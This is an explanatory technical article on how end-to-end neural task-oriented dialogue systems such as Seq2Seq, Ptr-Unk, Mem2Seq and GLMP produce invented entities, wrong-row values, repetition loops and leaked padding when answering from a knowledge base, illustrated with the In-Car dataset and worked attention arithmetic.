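# Failure modes of end-to-end neural dialogue systems: invented entities, repeated words, leaked padding and wrong values

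## How a dialogue system answers from a database, and how the answers go wrong

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to complete a task, such as booking a table or finding a petrol station. Unlike a general chatbot, it has to get specific facts right, such as whether a café is on Alger Drive, and it can only get them from a table called its knowledge base (KB). For decades engineers built these systems as chains of separate components, the last of which inserted a looked-up address into a ready-made sentence. From about 2016 researchers began training single neural networks to write the whole reply word by word. These networks make mistakes that the older systems could hardly make. They give a driver another business's address, name places that aren't in the KB, repeat a word three times, or print a symbol meant only for the machine in the middle of a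 sentence.

### A table with one tea shop in it

Madotto, Wu and Fung (2018), in *Mem2Seq*, a paper that proposed a network of the same name, printed a short conversation between a driver and a car's assistant. The assistant had these seven rows to answer from:

| Place | Type | Miles away | Traffic | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Westin | rest stop | 5 | moderate | 329 El Camino Real |
| Round Table | pizza restaurant | 4 | none | 113 Anton Ct |
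| Mandarin Roots | Chinese restaurant | 5 | none | 271 Springer Street |
| Palo Alto Cafe | coffee or tea place | 4 | moderate | 436 Alger Dr |
| Dominos | pizza restaurant | 6 | heavy | 776 Arastradero Rd |
| Stanford Express Care | hospital | 6 | none | 214 El Camino Real |
| Hotel Keen | rest stop | 2 | heavy | 578 Arbol Dr |

The columns are slots, and each entry in a column is a value. For Palo Alto Cafe, the slot "traffic" has the value "moderate". Researchers use "entity" loosely, both for the thing a row describes and for the values in the row, so Palo Alto Cafe, 436 Alger Dr and 4 miles all count as entities.

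The driver asked where to get tea. To answer, the assistant has to find the right row by matching "tea" to the only one of the seven places whose type is "coffee or tea place". It then has to take the distance and the address from that same row. The person who wrote the reference answer did both, first telling the driver that Palo Alto Cafe was 4 miles away and then, after the driver accepted the offer of an address, giving it as 436 Alger Dr.

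### Pipelines and end-to-end models

The older design goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. In their textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) credit GUS with setting the industrial pattern for more than thirty years. In its mature form, the design uses four components to produce a reply. An understanding component extracts slots and values from the latest utterance. A state tracker adds them to the belief state, a record of everything the user has asked for so far. A policy component selects the next action, which may be to ask, confirm or answer, and a generator puts that action into words.

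Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks for a cheaper restaurant, then specifies Thai food downtown. The belief state is then price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre. The system proposes a restaurant called The House and, when the user asks where it is, gives the address, 106 Regent Street.

Designers can train the generator in such a system on delexicalised sentences, in which placeholders stand for details such as the restaurant's name, neighbourhood and address. The generator then writes placeholders, and the system replaces them with values from the database query, so any address in the reply is one that the query returned.

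An error early in the pipeline can make the result wrong even if every later component works perfectly. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30, but the system records 11:30, so the appointment is an hour late. Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023) call this error propagation in their survey, *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*. They also object that pipeline components trained separately cannot share what they learn.

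*Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) compares neural networks with a rule-based pipeline that uses keyword search, a lexicon of entities, a knowledge-base query and hand-written reply templates. Crowd workers judged replies to 80 test dialogues. They gave the pipeline the highest average score for correctness, 3.96, against 3.70 and 3.52 for two neural networks, but the lowest for sounding human. In a live trial of 120 scenarios, the better of the two networks beat the pipeline on fluency, cooperativeness and humanlikeness. Eric and colleagues reasonably trust the live trial more, because real users supply newer and messier input, but the workers in it did not score correctness, the one quality on which the pipeline had won.

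An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network, trained to map the conversation and the KB directly to the reply. Qin and colleagues set the two designs side by side in symbols. Let $H$ be the conversation so far and $S$ the system's reply. A system with modules computes a belief state $B$ from $H$, queries the KB with $B$ to get results $D$, settles on an action $A$, and generates

$$S = f(H, B, D, A).$$

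A fully end-to-end system computes

$$S = f(H, KB).$$

The second formula is shorter and has no query. This design is attractive because nobody has to label belief states by hand and, as Madotto and colleagues point out, raw conversations and tables are enough for training. But the system also no longer selects a single row. Which row an address comes from now depends on numerical weights that the network computes afresh for each word.

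### Writing a reply one word at a time

The standard network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the conversation in order and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the words before it. Eric and colleagues write this vector as $h_i = \mathrm{LSTM}(\phi(x_i), h_{i-1})$, where $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector for the word by itself and LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. The decoder then produces the reply word by word, based on the words already written and what the encoder has passed along. In the simplest version, called sequence-to-sequence or Seq2Seq, the encoder passes along a single vector that has to hold everything in the conversation and the KB.

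Attention eases that bottleneck. At every step $t$, the decoder compares its current state with each encoder vector $h_i$, converts the scores into positive weights $a_{ti}$ that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum $\sum_i a_{ti} h_i$. Poupart (2026), in lectures at the University of Waterloo, describes the effect as aligning each output word with the input words relevant to it.

The function that converts scores into weights is the softmax, and the decoder uses it again to pick its words. It computes a score $o_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

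$$P(w) = \frac{e^{o_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{o_v}}.$$

The vocabulary in the dataset behind the tea-shop conversation has 1,601 entries. Their probabilities always sum to one, so some entry ranks highest at every step, whether or not the network has retrieved the right fact. The formula scores a distance or an address the same way it scores the word "the", and it doesn't check the highest-scoring entry against the KB. A vocabulary also includes a few entries that are not words, such as the padding symbol, which programmers use to make the sequences in a training batch equal in length.

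Training adjusts the network to make each word of the human's reply more probable. The network always receives the correct previous words, even if it would have produced different ones. This method is called teacher forcing. When the system is in use, there is no correct reply to supply, so the network's own last word becomes its next input. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Reed, Harrison and colleagues (2020) describe this switch in a system they built to write restaurant descriptions. Lecturers at the University of Toronto (2026) warn that teacher forcing causes exposure bias, meaning that the network gets no practice in continuing its own faulty sentences because it has only continued correct ones.

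Madotto and colleagues chose among the probabilities with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step and never revises earlier words. Suppose the decoder has written "and it's". A distance is now by far the most likely continuation, and the decoder outputs the most probable distance even if another is almost as probable.

### The In-Car dataset

The tea-shop conversation comes from a dataset that Eric and colleagues at Stanford and Ford released in 2017. Later researchers call it the In-Car Assistant dataset. It has 3,031 dialogues: 1,034 about a calendar, 1,000 about finding nearby places and 997 about the weather. On average, a dialogue has a little over five utterances of about nine words each.

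*A New Multi-Turn, Multi-Domain, Task-Oriented Dialogue Dataset* (Eric, 2017) describes dialogues that 241 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote in about six days. The dialogues were collected with the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person plays the machine. A worker playing the driver saw a task, such as finding out the temperature in San Mateo over the next two days, and wrote one line. A worker playing the car assistant saw the conversation so far and a KB that the driver could not see, and wrote one line in reply.

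Each dialogue comes with its own KB of six or seven rows and five to seven attributes. The researchers filled each cell by drawing a value uniformly at random from a list for that attribute, so some combinations are implausible. In one of the weather tables that Madotto and colleagues reprint, San Jose has snow on Tuesday with a low of 90°F. A system can't infer such values from general knowledge and has to read them from the table.

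Knowledge of other KBs is not much help either. The hospital Stanford Express Care is 6 miles away in the table above, 3 miles away in another KB that Madotto and colleagues print, and 1 mile away in one from Eric and colleagues. A network therefore cannot memorize the distance and has to read it from the current KB. Addresses are more awkward because some stay the same across KBs and others change. The hospital is at 214 El Camino Real in all three tables, so a network could get that right from memory. But Cafe Venetia, a tea place in other KBs, is at 269 Alger Dr in one and at 329 El Camino Real in another, so a memorized address could be wrong.

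Unlike the other dialogues, roughly half of the calendar dialogues need no KB, because the driver is giving an instruction, such as to set a reminder for a meeting at 3pm, and the system needs only the facts the driver has just stated.

### What the networks replied

Madotto and colleagues ran four models on the tea-shop conversation: plain Seq2Seq, Seq2Seq with attention, Ptr-Unk ("pointer to unknown"), and their own Mem2Seq. The last two can copy a word by selecting its position in the input instead of choosing it from the vocabulary.

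Asked where to get tea, Mem2Seq named Palo Alto Cafe and gave its correct distance. The attention model offered a place that serves tea "5 miles away", without naming it. That distance is in the KB, but it belongs to The Westin and Mandarin Roots. Plain Seq2Seq replied "I have a away from away would you like the address". This reply keeps the structure of a training sentence, something like "I have a *place* that is *so many miles* away", but omits the place and the distance.

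In the second round, after the driver has said yes to the address, the attention model replies in good English, but all three facts in its reply are false.

- The address it gives is 329 El Camino Real, which is The Westin's. This is a wrong-row value: a value that the KB does contain, but in the row of a different entity from the one under discussion.
- It puts the café "3 miles away". No row has that distance. An entity in the reply that appears in neither the KB nor the conversation is an invented entity, and the term covers a made-up distance as well as a made-up restaurant.
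- It adds that "there is no traffic". Three of the seven places have no traffic, but the café's row has moderate traffic, so this is another wrong-row value.

The reply alone does not show how the address got there. The network may have taken it from The Westin's row, or it may have reproduced a pairing from its training dialogues, since 329 El Camino Real is a tea place's address in at least one other KB. "Wrong-row value" therefore describes only how the error looks when compared with the table.

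Plain Seq2Seq answered "The is at at". The name and the address are missing again, and a second "at" appears where the address should be. A repetition loop is a word or phrase that a network keeps repeating unnecessarily. This one is very short. With the same KB format and other questions, the baselines produced longer ones, such as "is is is" and "the the the".

Ptr-Unk replied "Palo Alto Cafe is 4 miles away and PAD is no traffic". The café and distance are right, but the padding symbol appears in place of "there", followed by the same false statement about traffic as in the attention model's reply. A filler symbol in a reply is called padding leakage. The driver would at least notice this error, while nothing in the attention model's fluent sentence would make anyone suspect The Westin's address.

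The remaining error is a misread request, in which the system wrongly records or repeats a value the user stated. The tea-shop conversation has no example, because the driver states no values beyond wanting tea, but another conversation in the paper's supplement does. The driver asks for a reminder about football at 1pm on the 11th, with Marie. The attention model schedules it for the 15th, gives that date twice, and leaves Marie out. The user never mentioned the 15th, so the date could also be classed as an invention. It differs from the other inventions because the user had stated the correct value, and the system did not need to search a table to find it.

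Madotto and colleagues selected all these replies as illustrations. The In-Car test set has 304 dialogues, and the paper and its supplement show replies for ten. The researchers write that Mem2Seq responds correctly in both of the main text's examples, though in the second only one of the three versions they tested did so. In the supplement, however, Mem2Seq places Palo Alto Cafe 6 miles away when the cafe's row has 1 mile. The printed replies show that each error occurs, but not how often, or whether loops are more common than wrong addresses.

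### Older names for the same errors

Most writing on the subject calls such errors hallucinations and divides them into two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. In its example, a generator receives a hotel's name, Pickwick Hotel, and its price range, moderate. Describing the hotel as high-priced is an intrinsic hallucination, while placing it in San Diego is extrinsic because the input has no location, though the claim might be true.

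Ji and colleagues warn that end-to-end dialogue systems can mention entities that appear "out of nowhere". For example, a system might recommend Raffles Hotel, which is in Singapore, to a user looking for a room in Hong Kong. They considered the problem underexplored at the time.

Reed and colleagues used a finer scheme for a network that was given a list of a restaurant's attributes and values and asked to write a description. They counted deletions (a value the text leaves out), repetitions (an attribute stated more than once), substitutions (an attribute given the wrong value, such as good food where the input had bad) and hallucinations (an attribute not in the input). The slot error rate is the total number of these errors divided by the number of slots in the input. Because the generator never has to find a database row, the scheme has no category for a wrong value taken from an adjacent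 row.

| Error | Example | Ji and colleagues | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | "3 miles"; Raffles Hotel | intrinsic if the KB has another value for that slot, otherwise extrinsic | substitution or hallucination |
| Wrong-row value | 329 El Camino Real | intrinsic | substitution |
| Misread request | the 15th for the 11th | intrinsic | substitution |
| Repetition loop | "at at" | neither | repetition, if a whole attribute recurs |
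| Padding leakage | "PAD is no traffic" | neither | no category |

Invented entities fall on both sides of the two-way split, because a statement can contradict the KB only if the KB has information on that point. "3 miles" contradicts the café's row, which has 4. Naming a hotel that isn't in the KB contradicts nothing in it. In both cases, though, the network has produced something it could not have read anywhere in its input, and that matters more to someone trying to repair the network than whether the statement contradicts the KB.

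Repetition loops and leaked padding contain no claims, so they cannot contradict a source or go beyond it. However, Ji and colleagues' broadest definition of hallucination includes text that is merely nonsensical, and they separately mention "degeneration", which is output that is incoherent or gets stuck in repetition.

Reed and colleagues include a category, deletion, that matches none of the five errors. Deletions were the most frequent error in 200 of their system's outputs that two experts checked by hand, and plain Seq2Seq left out the café's name in both of its tea-shop replies. An omission does less harm than a false address, because the driver can see that the answer is incomplete and ask again. Omissions often occur with loops, as in "The is at at", where the repeated word takes the place of the missing one.

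Broader lists of conversational errors are of limited use here. Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, started with a published taxonomy of 17 error types, most of which concern how a reply fits the conversation, such as ignoring a question or changing the subject. After reviewing 1,200 dialogues from six datasets, they found that it had no category for a system that gets the slots wrong, so they added one, the attribute error. This category would include both a date that the system misheard from the user and an address that it took from the wrong row of a table, although the correct date was in the user's sentence and the correct address was in the database.

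## How neural models read and copy from the database

An end-to-end network doesn't use a query to fetch values from the KB, so an address can be correct and complete in the KB and still not reach the reply. Qin and colleagues call a system fully end-to-end only if its access to the KB is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the network's parameters changes the result slightly. Training can then work out which way to adjust each parameter. Selecting a single row outright is not differentiable, so these networks instead spread numerical weight over everything in their input, and a value reaches the reply if it receives enough weight. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers gave networks increasingly direct routes from a table cell to a word in the reply.

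### Plain encoding and attention

A plain Seq2Seq model reads the KB and the conversation as one long sequence, and the encoder's last vector $h_n$ becomes the decoder's starting state $s_0$. In *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019), a thesis by one of the designers of Mem2Seq, the rest of the computation takes two formulas:

$$s_t = \mathrm{RNN}(y_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad P(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W s_t + b).$$

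Here $y_{t-1}$ is the previous word of the reply, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. Neither formula includes the KB, so the decoder can use only the KB information that fits into $h_n$. An In-Car dialogue has 66 entries in its KB on average, and $h_n$ had 512 numbers in the version that Madotto and colleagues tested.

With attention, the decoder also uses the weighted sum of the encoder vectors, $c_t = \sum_i a_{ti} h_i$, and the output becomes

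$$P(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W[s_t; c_t] + b),$$

where the semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The KB is now in the formula, but as a blend. If the weights are 40% on "4 miles", 35% on "5 miles" and the rest elsewhere, $c_t$ is a mixture that corresponds to no distance in particular, and the output layer has to turn it back into a word. Even with all the weight on the right cell, the word still comes from the vocabulary, so a value that was absent from the training data can't come out at all.

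### Pointing at the input

Ptr-Unk removes that restriction. Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Pointing the Unknown Words*, designed it for translation and summarization, where a fixed vocabulary often lacks the names that a text needs. The network computes two distributions at every step. One, $w_t$, covers a shortlist of common words, and the other, $l_t$, covers the positions in the input and can simply reuse the attention weights. A small switching network outputs a number $d_t$ between 0 and 1, and the network joins the two distributions into one list,

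$$[\,d_t\,w_t\,;\ (1-d_t)\,l_t\,],$$

from which it takes the highest entry. If that entry is a position, the network copies the word found there. If the right word is in neither the shortlist nor the input, training steers the switch towards the shortlist, which then outputs a symbol for "unknown word".

In a small synthetic test, a network had to name the rarest word in a seven-word sequence drawn from a vocabulary of 600. It was wrong 48.2% of the time with an ordinary softmax and 17.4% of the time when it used pointing for the 60 rarest words.

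A shortlist word can have the highest entry in the list even when the switch gives copying more weight. Suppose $d_t$ is 0.4, so copying has 60% of the total. If the best position holds only 30% of the location distribution, its entry is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. A word with 50% of the shortlist distribution has a higher entry, 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20.

Madotto and colleagues tested Ptr-Unk on two kinds of conversation. The bAbI dialogues are simulated restaurant conversations with regular wording. In the bAbI task of giving extra information about a restaurant, which involves only about seven KB entries, the attention model produced exactly the expected reply 57.2% of the time and Ptr-Unk 100%, even when the test used entities absent from training. On the In-Car data, which has many more entries and human wording, Ptr-Unk did little better than the attention model. When one driver asked for a tea house,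 Ptr-Unk answered "We're 6 miles away from whole foods". Whole Foods is in that KB, but it's a grocery store 2 miles away, and the places 6 miles away are a Chinese restaurant and a pizza restaurant.

### Adding a score for each KB entry

In Ptr-Unk, a KB cell is one more position in a long text. The Key-Value Retrieval Network of Eric and colleagues stores the table separately, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (dinner, time, 8pm). A KB yields at most 230 triples. The subject and relation form the key, and the object is the value. The key's vector $k_j$ is the sum of the word vectors of the subject and relation.

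At each step the network scores every key against the decoder's state and adds the scores to those of the vocabulary:

$$u_{tj} = r^\top \tanh\big(W_2' \tanh(W_1'[k_j; s_t])\big), \qquad o_t = U[s_t; c_t] + \bar v_t.$$

In $\bar v_t$, the entry for triple $j$'s value is $u_{tj}$, and the entry for every ordinary word is zero. A single softmax over $o_t$ then assigns probabilities to the ordinary words and the triples' values together. For "What time is my meeting?", a high score on the key (meeting, time) raises the chance that the next token is the meeting's time.

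The token is a canonical stand-in, *meeting_time*, rather than "5pm" itself, and the system converts it afterwards by looking it up in the KB. The network doesn't have to learn every possible time, but some of the work now happens outside it. In one of Eric and colleagues' tables, a driver has three optometrist appointments, at 10am, 7pm and 4pm, and a stand-in built from the event and the slot is the same for all three. Madotto and colleagues criticize the approach on these grounds, arguing that the network learns a language of stand-ins rather than how to access the KB.

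Eric and colleagues describe the conversion differently in their account of the experiments. A reverse lexicon samples the wording of an entity according to how often each form occurred in the training and validation dialogues. If an entity's address changes from one KB to another, this sampling could print an address from another dialogue even when the network had chosen correctly.

Entity F1 measures, out of 100, how well the entities in a system's replies match those in the human replies, and both missing and wrong entities lower it. The full model scored 48.0. Removing only the KB scores lowered this to 30.0, and removing only the attention to the conversation lowered it to 40.9. On weather, however, a network that could copy only from the conversation scored 50.1, against 47.0 for the full model, probably because a good weather answer repeats the city and day the driver has just mentioned.

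Competition between ordinary words and KB values can also produce sentences whose parts don't fit together. One reply described a dinner as "on the 1st at 6 pm with your jon". The date, time and guest are all correct, but "your" fits the other dinner in the calendar, which is with a brother.

### Repeated reading and a switch

Mem2Seq copies the actual value rather than a placeholder. Its memory holds both the conversation and the KB. Each word of the conversation is tagged with its speaker and turn, and each KB triple is stored as the sum of the vectors for its subject, relation and object. When the network points at (The Westin, distance, 5 miles), it outputs the object, "5 miles".

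The network reads this memory several times for each word it writes. Each pass is called a hop. A recurrent network supplies the query $q^1$, based on the word just written, and every pass $k$ computes

$$p_i^k = \mathrm{softmax}\big((q^k)^\top C_i^k\big), \qquad o^k = \sum_i p_i^k\, C_i^{k+1}, \qquad q^{k+1} = q^k + o^k.$$

The vector $C_i^k$ represents memory entry $i$ on pass $k$, and the weight $p_i^k$ measures how well that entry matches the query. The weighted sum read from memory is $o^k$. The network adds $o^k$ to the query, which changes what the next pass matches. The result of the first pass helps to compute a distribution over the vocabulary, $P_{vocab}$, and the weights of the last pass are the pointer distribution, $P_{ptr}$. Madotto and colleagues expected the first pass to spread its weight loosely and the last to put nearly all of it on one entry.

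The memory has one extra entry, the sentinel, which switches between the two distributions. If the sentinel has the highest weight in $P_{ptr}$, the network writes the top word of $P_{vocab}$. Otherwise it copies the entry with the highest weight. This is a hard gate because each word comes from only one of the distributions.

To train the pointer, the researchers needed a correct memory position for every word of the human replies. They used the last position that holds the word, or the sentinel if no position does. This can select the wrong row when two rows share a value. In the tea-shop KB, for example, The Westin and Mandarin Roots are both 5 miles away. If the memory keeps the table's order and the right answer is The Westin's distance, the training target is the entry for Mandarin Roots. The copied words are the same, so the loss doesn't penalize this, but the network is trained to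 answer a question about one place from another place's row. Three of the seven places in that table, The Westin, Round Table and Dominos, would get another row's distance as their target.

### One decoding step by hand

Suppose Mem2Seq has written "Palo Alto Cafe is" and the next word should be the distance, which the dataset treats as a single token. To keep the arithmetic short, the memory below has only three KB entries and the sentinel. The scores are invented values of $(q^K)^\top C_i^K$ on the last pass $K$, and the softmax turns them into probabilities.

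| Memory entry | Score, sharp | Probability | Score, flat | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Cafe, distance, 4 miles | 5.0 | 93.0% | 1.0 | 29.6% |
| The Westin, distance, 5 miles | 2.0 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 32.7% |
| Hotel Keen, distance, 2 miles | 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.9 | 26.8% |
| Sentinel | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 10.9% |

In the sharp case, the café's probability is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{148.4}{159.5} \approx 0.93,$$

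and the network writes "4 miles". The scores could shift a good deal without changing the outcome. In the flat case The Westin is ahead by a tenth of a point, and greedy decoding writes "5 miles". The next word is "away" in either case, and nothing in the finished sentence reveals that one distance had 93% of the weight and the other less than a third.

If the sentinel's score in the flat case rises from 0 to 1.2, its probability becomes 28.9%, the highest of the four. The three distances still have a combined probability of 71.1%, but the hard gate discards it and takes the word from $P_{vocab}$. Since $P_{vocab}$ covers every distance in the training data, the reply may now include "3 miles".

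In one of the printed calendar replies, the six-pass version of Mem2Seq told a driver that a tennis match was on Monday at 11am, but the match was on Tuesday. Neither the KB nor the driver's question contains "Monday", so the pointer could not have copied it and the word must have come from the vocabulary.

### Scores on the In-Car data

Madotto and colleagues report these entity F1 scores:

| Model | All | Calendar | Weather | Navigation |
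|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Seq2Seq | 10.3 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 19.9 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 10.8 |
| Ptr-Unk | 22.7 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Mem2Seq, one pass | 32.4 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 24.6 |
| Mem2Seq, three passes | 33.4 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 20.0 |
| Mem2Seq, six passes | 23.6 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 4.4 |

The 48.0 of the Key-Value Retrieval Network doesn't belong in this table, because Eric and colleagues scored the stand-ins and not the actual values.

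Overall scores are higher for models that access the KB more directly, and Mem2Seq with three passes scores highest. But the advantage of three passes over one comes entirely from the calendar dialogues, about half of which need no KB. In navigation, where the system has to find a place and its details, one pass scored higher than three, and six passes lowered the score to 4.4, below plain Seq2Seq.

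From plots of the attention weights, Madotto and colleagues observed that Mem2Seq tends to make mistakes when attention in the last pass is not sharp, and they attributed some of these mistakes to too few passes. The plots come from a bAbI task in which the system recommends restaurants in order of rating. Accuracy on that task did rise with more passes, from 87.0% with one to 94.5% with three and 94.7% with six. The In-Car results don't follow that pattern, which complicates the explanation.

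A simplified case shows why a sharper pointer need not be a more accurate one. Assume that the memory vectors are at right angles to one another and all have squared length $\ell$. An entry's score on the next pass is then

$$(q^k + o^k)^\top C_i^{k+1} = (q^k)^\top C_i^{k+1} + \ell\, p_i^k.$$

Every entry gets a bonus in proportion to the weight it already has. With $\ell = 10$, the flat probabilities from the worked step and an unchanged first term, The Westin's lead over the café grows from 0.1 to about 0.4. The addition by itself widens any existing lead, although a trained network uses different vectors on each pass and can learn to correct an early one.

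Mem2Seq can also produce incoherent output. When a driver asked for the nearest gas station, it replied "The nearest gas station is gas station which is you you". The KB had one gas station, Valero, 5 miles away, but the reply contains neither its name nor its distance. The pointer could have copied "gas station" from either the driver's question or Valero's row. None of the four models answered that question.

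### Writing a sketch first

In his thesis, Wu lists two faults he found in Mem2Seq, copying the wrong entity and writing sentences that aren't fluent. *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) describes GLMP, a successor he had already worked on. In GLMP, a recurrent network writes a sketch of the reply and a pointer fills it in. The sketch for the café would be "@poi is @distance away", where @poi stands for the name of a place. The researchers make the training sketches by replacing the entities in the human replies with such tags, which requires a list of the entities and their types.

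Before the decoder starts, GLMP gives each memory entry $i$ a number between 0 and 1,

$$g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q^\top c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the entry's vector and $q$ summarizes the conversation. These numbers are the global pointer. They don't have to add up to one, so several entries can score highly, as they should when a reply needs a name and a distance. The training target is 1 for every entry whose object occurs in the human's reply. A reply with "4 miles" in it therefore marks Round Table's distance as relevant along with the café's.

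When the sketch reaches a tag, the network multiplies each entry's vector by $g_i$ and then points as Mem2Seq does. In the flat case above, let $g$ be 0.95 for the café's distance and 0.1 for the other two. With a single pass, the scores 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 become 0.95, 0.11 and 0.09. Leaving out the sentinel's counterpart, the café's distance gets 54% of the probability and the others get 23% each. If the filter had favoured The Westin instead, the wrong distance would have had a similar lead.

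GLMP also records which memory positions it has copied from and blocks them for the rest of the reply. This prevents it from filling two tags from the same position, but the network that writes the sketch can still repeat ordinary words.

With three passes, GLMP reached an entity F1 of 59.97 on the In-Car data, against 33.4 for Mem2Seq under the same scoring. In navigation, it scored 52.98 against 20.0. Crowd workers comparing replies in 200 dialogues also rated it higher than Mem2Seq for appropriateness and humanlikeness. Removing the global pointer from the one-pass version lowered its score from 57.25 to 45.78. In a plotted example, attention without the global pointer was divided among several places and addresses, and adding the pointer concentrated it on the right ones. Six passes again scored lower than three, at 53.54.

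Wu and colleagues describe the errors that remained. The network often failed when several rows fitted the request, such as two doctor's appointments. Sometimes it copied the wrong kind of value, such as a distance for an address tag. In a weather example, GLMP wrote a suitable sketch but filled it in to say that Danville would have clear skies on Thursday, when the forecast was dew.

### Where each error can enter

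| Design | Invented entity | Wrong-row value | Misread request | Repetition loop | Padding leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Seq2Seq | vocabulary softmax | compression into one vector | compression into one vector | decoder state | vocabulary softmax |
| Attention | vocabulary softmax | weights on the KB | weights on the conversation | weights or decoder state | vocabulary softmax |
| Ptr-Unk | switch, then shortlist | location softmax | location softmax | either softmax | either softmax |
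| Key-Value Retrieval Network | shared softmax | KB scores or final lookup | attention to the conversation | shared softmax | shared softmax |
| Mem2Seq | sentinel, then vocabulary | last pass | last pass or sentinel | pointer or vocabulary | sentinel, then vocabulary |
| GLMP | sketch, if it has a value in place of a tag | global or local pointer | global or local pointer | sketch | sketch |

Copying protects against invented entities much better than against values from the wrong row. Ptr-Unk and Mem2Seq can invent an entity only if the switch selects the vocabulary when it should have selected the input. A wrong-row value can occur even when the switch works correctly, because the pointer only has to copy a genuine entry from the wrong row. Storing the database as triples makes this error easier to make because, as Qin and colleagues note, triples leave out the relationship between entities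 in the same row. The café's distance and address, for example, are separate memory entries connected only by the café's name.

### A table in a prompt

An assistant built on a current language model can receive the same table as text in its prompt. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted sum of information from the positions before it and adds the result to its own vector, much as Mem2Seq adds $o^k$ to its query. Wu and colleagues pointed out this resemblance in 2019. The usual transformer has no sentinel or separate pointer distribution. Its attention can carry the content of a cell to the position where the model predicts the next word, but the word comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, as in the attention model of the tea-shop conversation.

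In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined 16 language models and found a common pattern. Early layers spread their attention over the table, middle layers concentrate it on the cells that matter for the question, and late layers strengthen the effect of those cells on the output. For 200 lookup questions, they recorded the 20 cells that received the most attention in the middle layers. The correct cell was missing from these 20 in 52.8% of a Llama model's wrong answers and 74.4% of a Qwen model's. These counts support, for a different architecture, what Madotto and colleagues saw in a few plots. However, in nearly half of its wrong answers, the Llama model's middle layers had attended to the correct cell. Mem2Seq, by contrast, outputs the correct word if the correct cell has the highest weight on the last pass.

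Something like a triple also seems to form inside these models. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave two models with 8 billion parameters short texts containing several facts about each of several people or objects. From the vector for a fact, they could read off its entity and relation, like the row and column of a cell in a grid. When they shifted the vectors along one of these directions, the score of the correct answer fell and that of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) presents evidence that models use the name in the question and a kind of internal pointer to the answer, as well as the order of the entries.

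Unlike Mem2Seq's memory, a prompt has an order, and the order affects which errors occur. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models tables of 256 cells and asked for one value at a time. Most wrong answers were real cells from the table. When a table with 4 rows and 64 columns was written out row by row, one model's answer came from the right row 69.0% of the time but from the right column only 4.0%. When a table with 64 rows and 4 columns was written out column by column, the same model found the right column 77.0% of the time and the right row 7.0%. In a navigation table, this second kind of error would give the driver the distance to the wrong place. Writing such a long, narrow table out row by row instead raised accuracy by 42 to 54 percentage points.

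## Invented entities

A driver in the In-Car test set wanted a place with hot tea, and the attention model answered "There is a Pizza Chicago and Teavana". The knowledge base listed Teavana, 6 miles away, but not Pizza Chicago. Another driver had heard about two grocery stores and asked for the one that avoids heavy traffic. The correct answer was Sigona Farmers Market, but the attention model replied "Chef Chu s is located at 593 Arrowhead way".

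Madotto and colleagues printed both conversations along with their KBs. The second reply names Chef Chu's, a Chinese restaurant, and gives its address as 593 Arrowhead Way, but neither the name nor the address appears in the second driver's KB. Both appear in the KB of a third conversation, about gas stations, which lists Chef Chu's at that address. The network had matched the name with the correct address without receiving that table. Since the third conversation also belongs to the test set, the network must have learned the pairing from training dialogues.

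### What stays the same from one table to the next

The navigation tables in print show why a network could learn such a pairing. Madotto and colleagues give five, and Raghu, Gupta and Mausam (2018), in *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, reprint parts of two more. Eleven places occur in at least two of the seven. Six of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Place | Address | Miles away | Traffic |
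|---|---|---|---|
| The Westin | 329 El Camino Real | 5, 4, 2 | moderate, none, moderate |
| Whole Foods | 819 Alma St | 2, 1, 2 | heavy, heavy, heavy |
| P.F. Chang's | 669 El Camino Real | 6, 1 | moderate, none |
| Teavana | 145 Amherst St | 6, 4 | heavy, none |
| Cafe Venetia | 269 Alger Dr | 4, 5 | none, moderate |
| Tom's house | 580 Van Ness Ave | 1, 1 | none, heavy |

Across the seven tables, all eleven places keep the same address, but ten change distance at least once and seven change traffic. Eric and colleagues' random draws explain the changes in distance and traffic, but the addresses must usually have come with the names. Cafe Venetia's other address, mentioned earlier, is an exception, and seven tables are a tiny sample of about a thousand.

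Every human reply that gives Chef Chu's address has the same words after the name, so each training update on such a reply makes that address more probable. After enough updates, the name alone makes the address probable, whatever the KB contains. Distances vary between dialogues, so one update raises the probability of "3 miles" after the name and the next lowers it by raising that of "5 miles". The network can therefore retain only how common each distance is.

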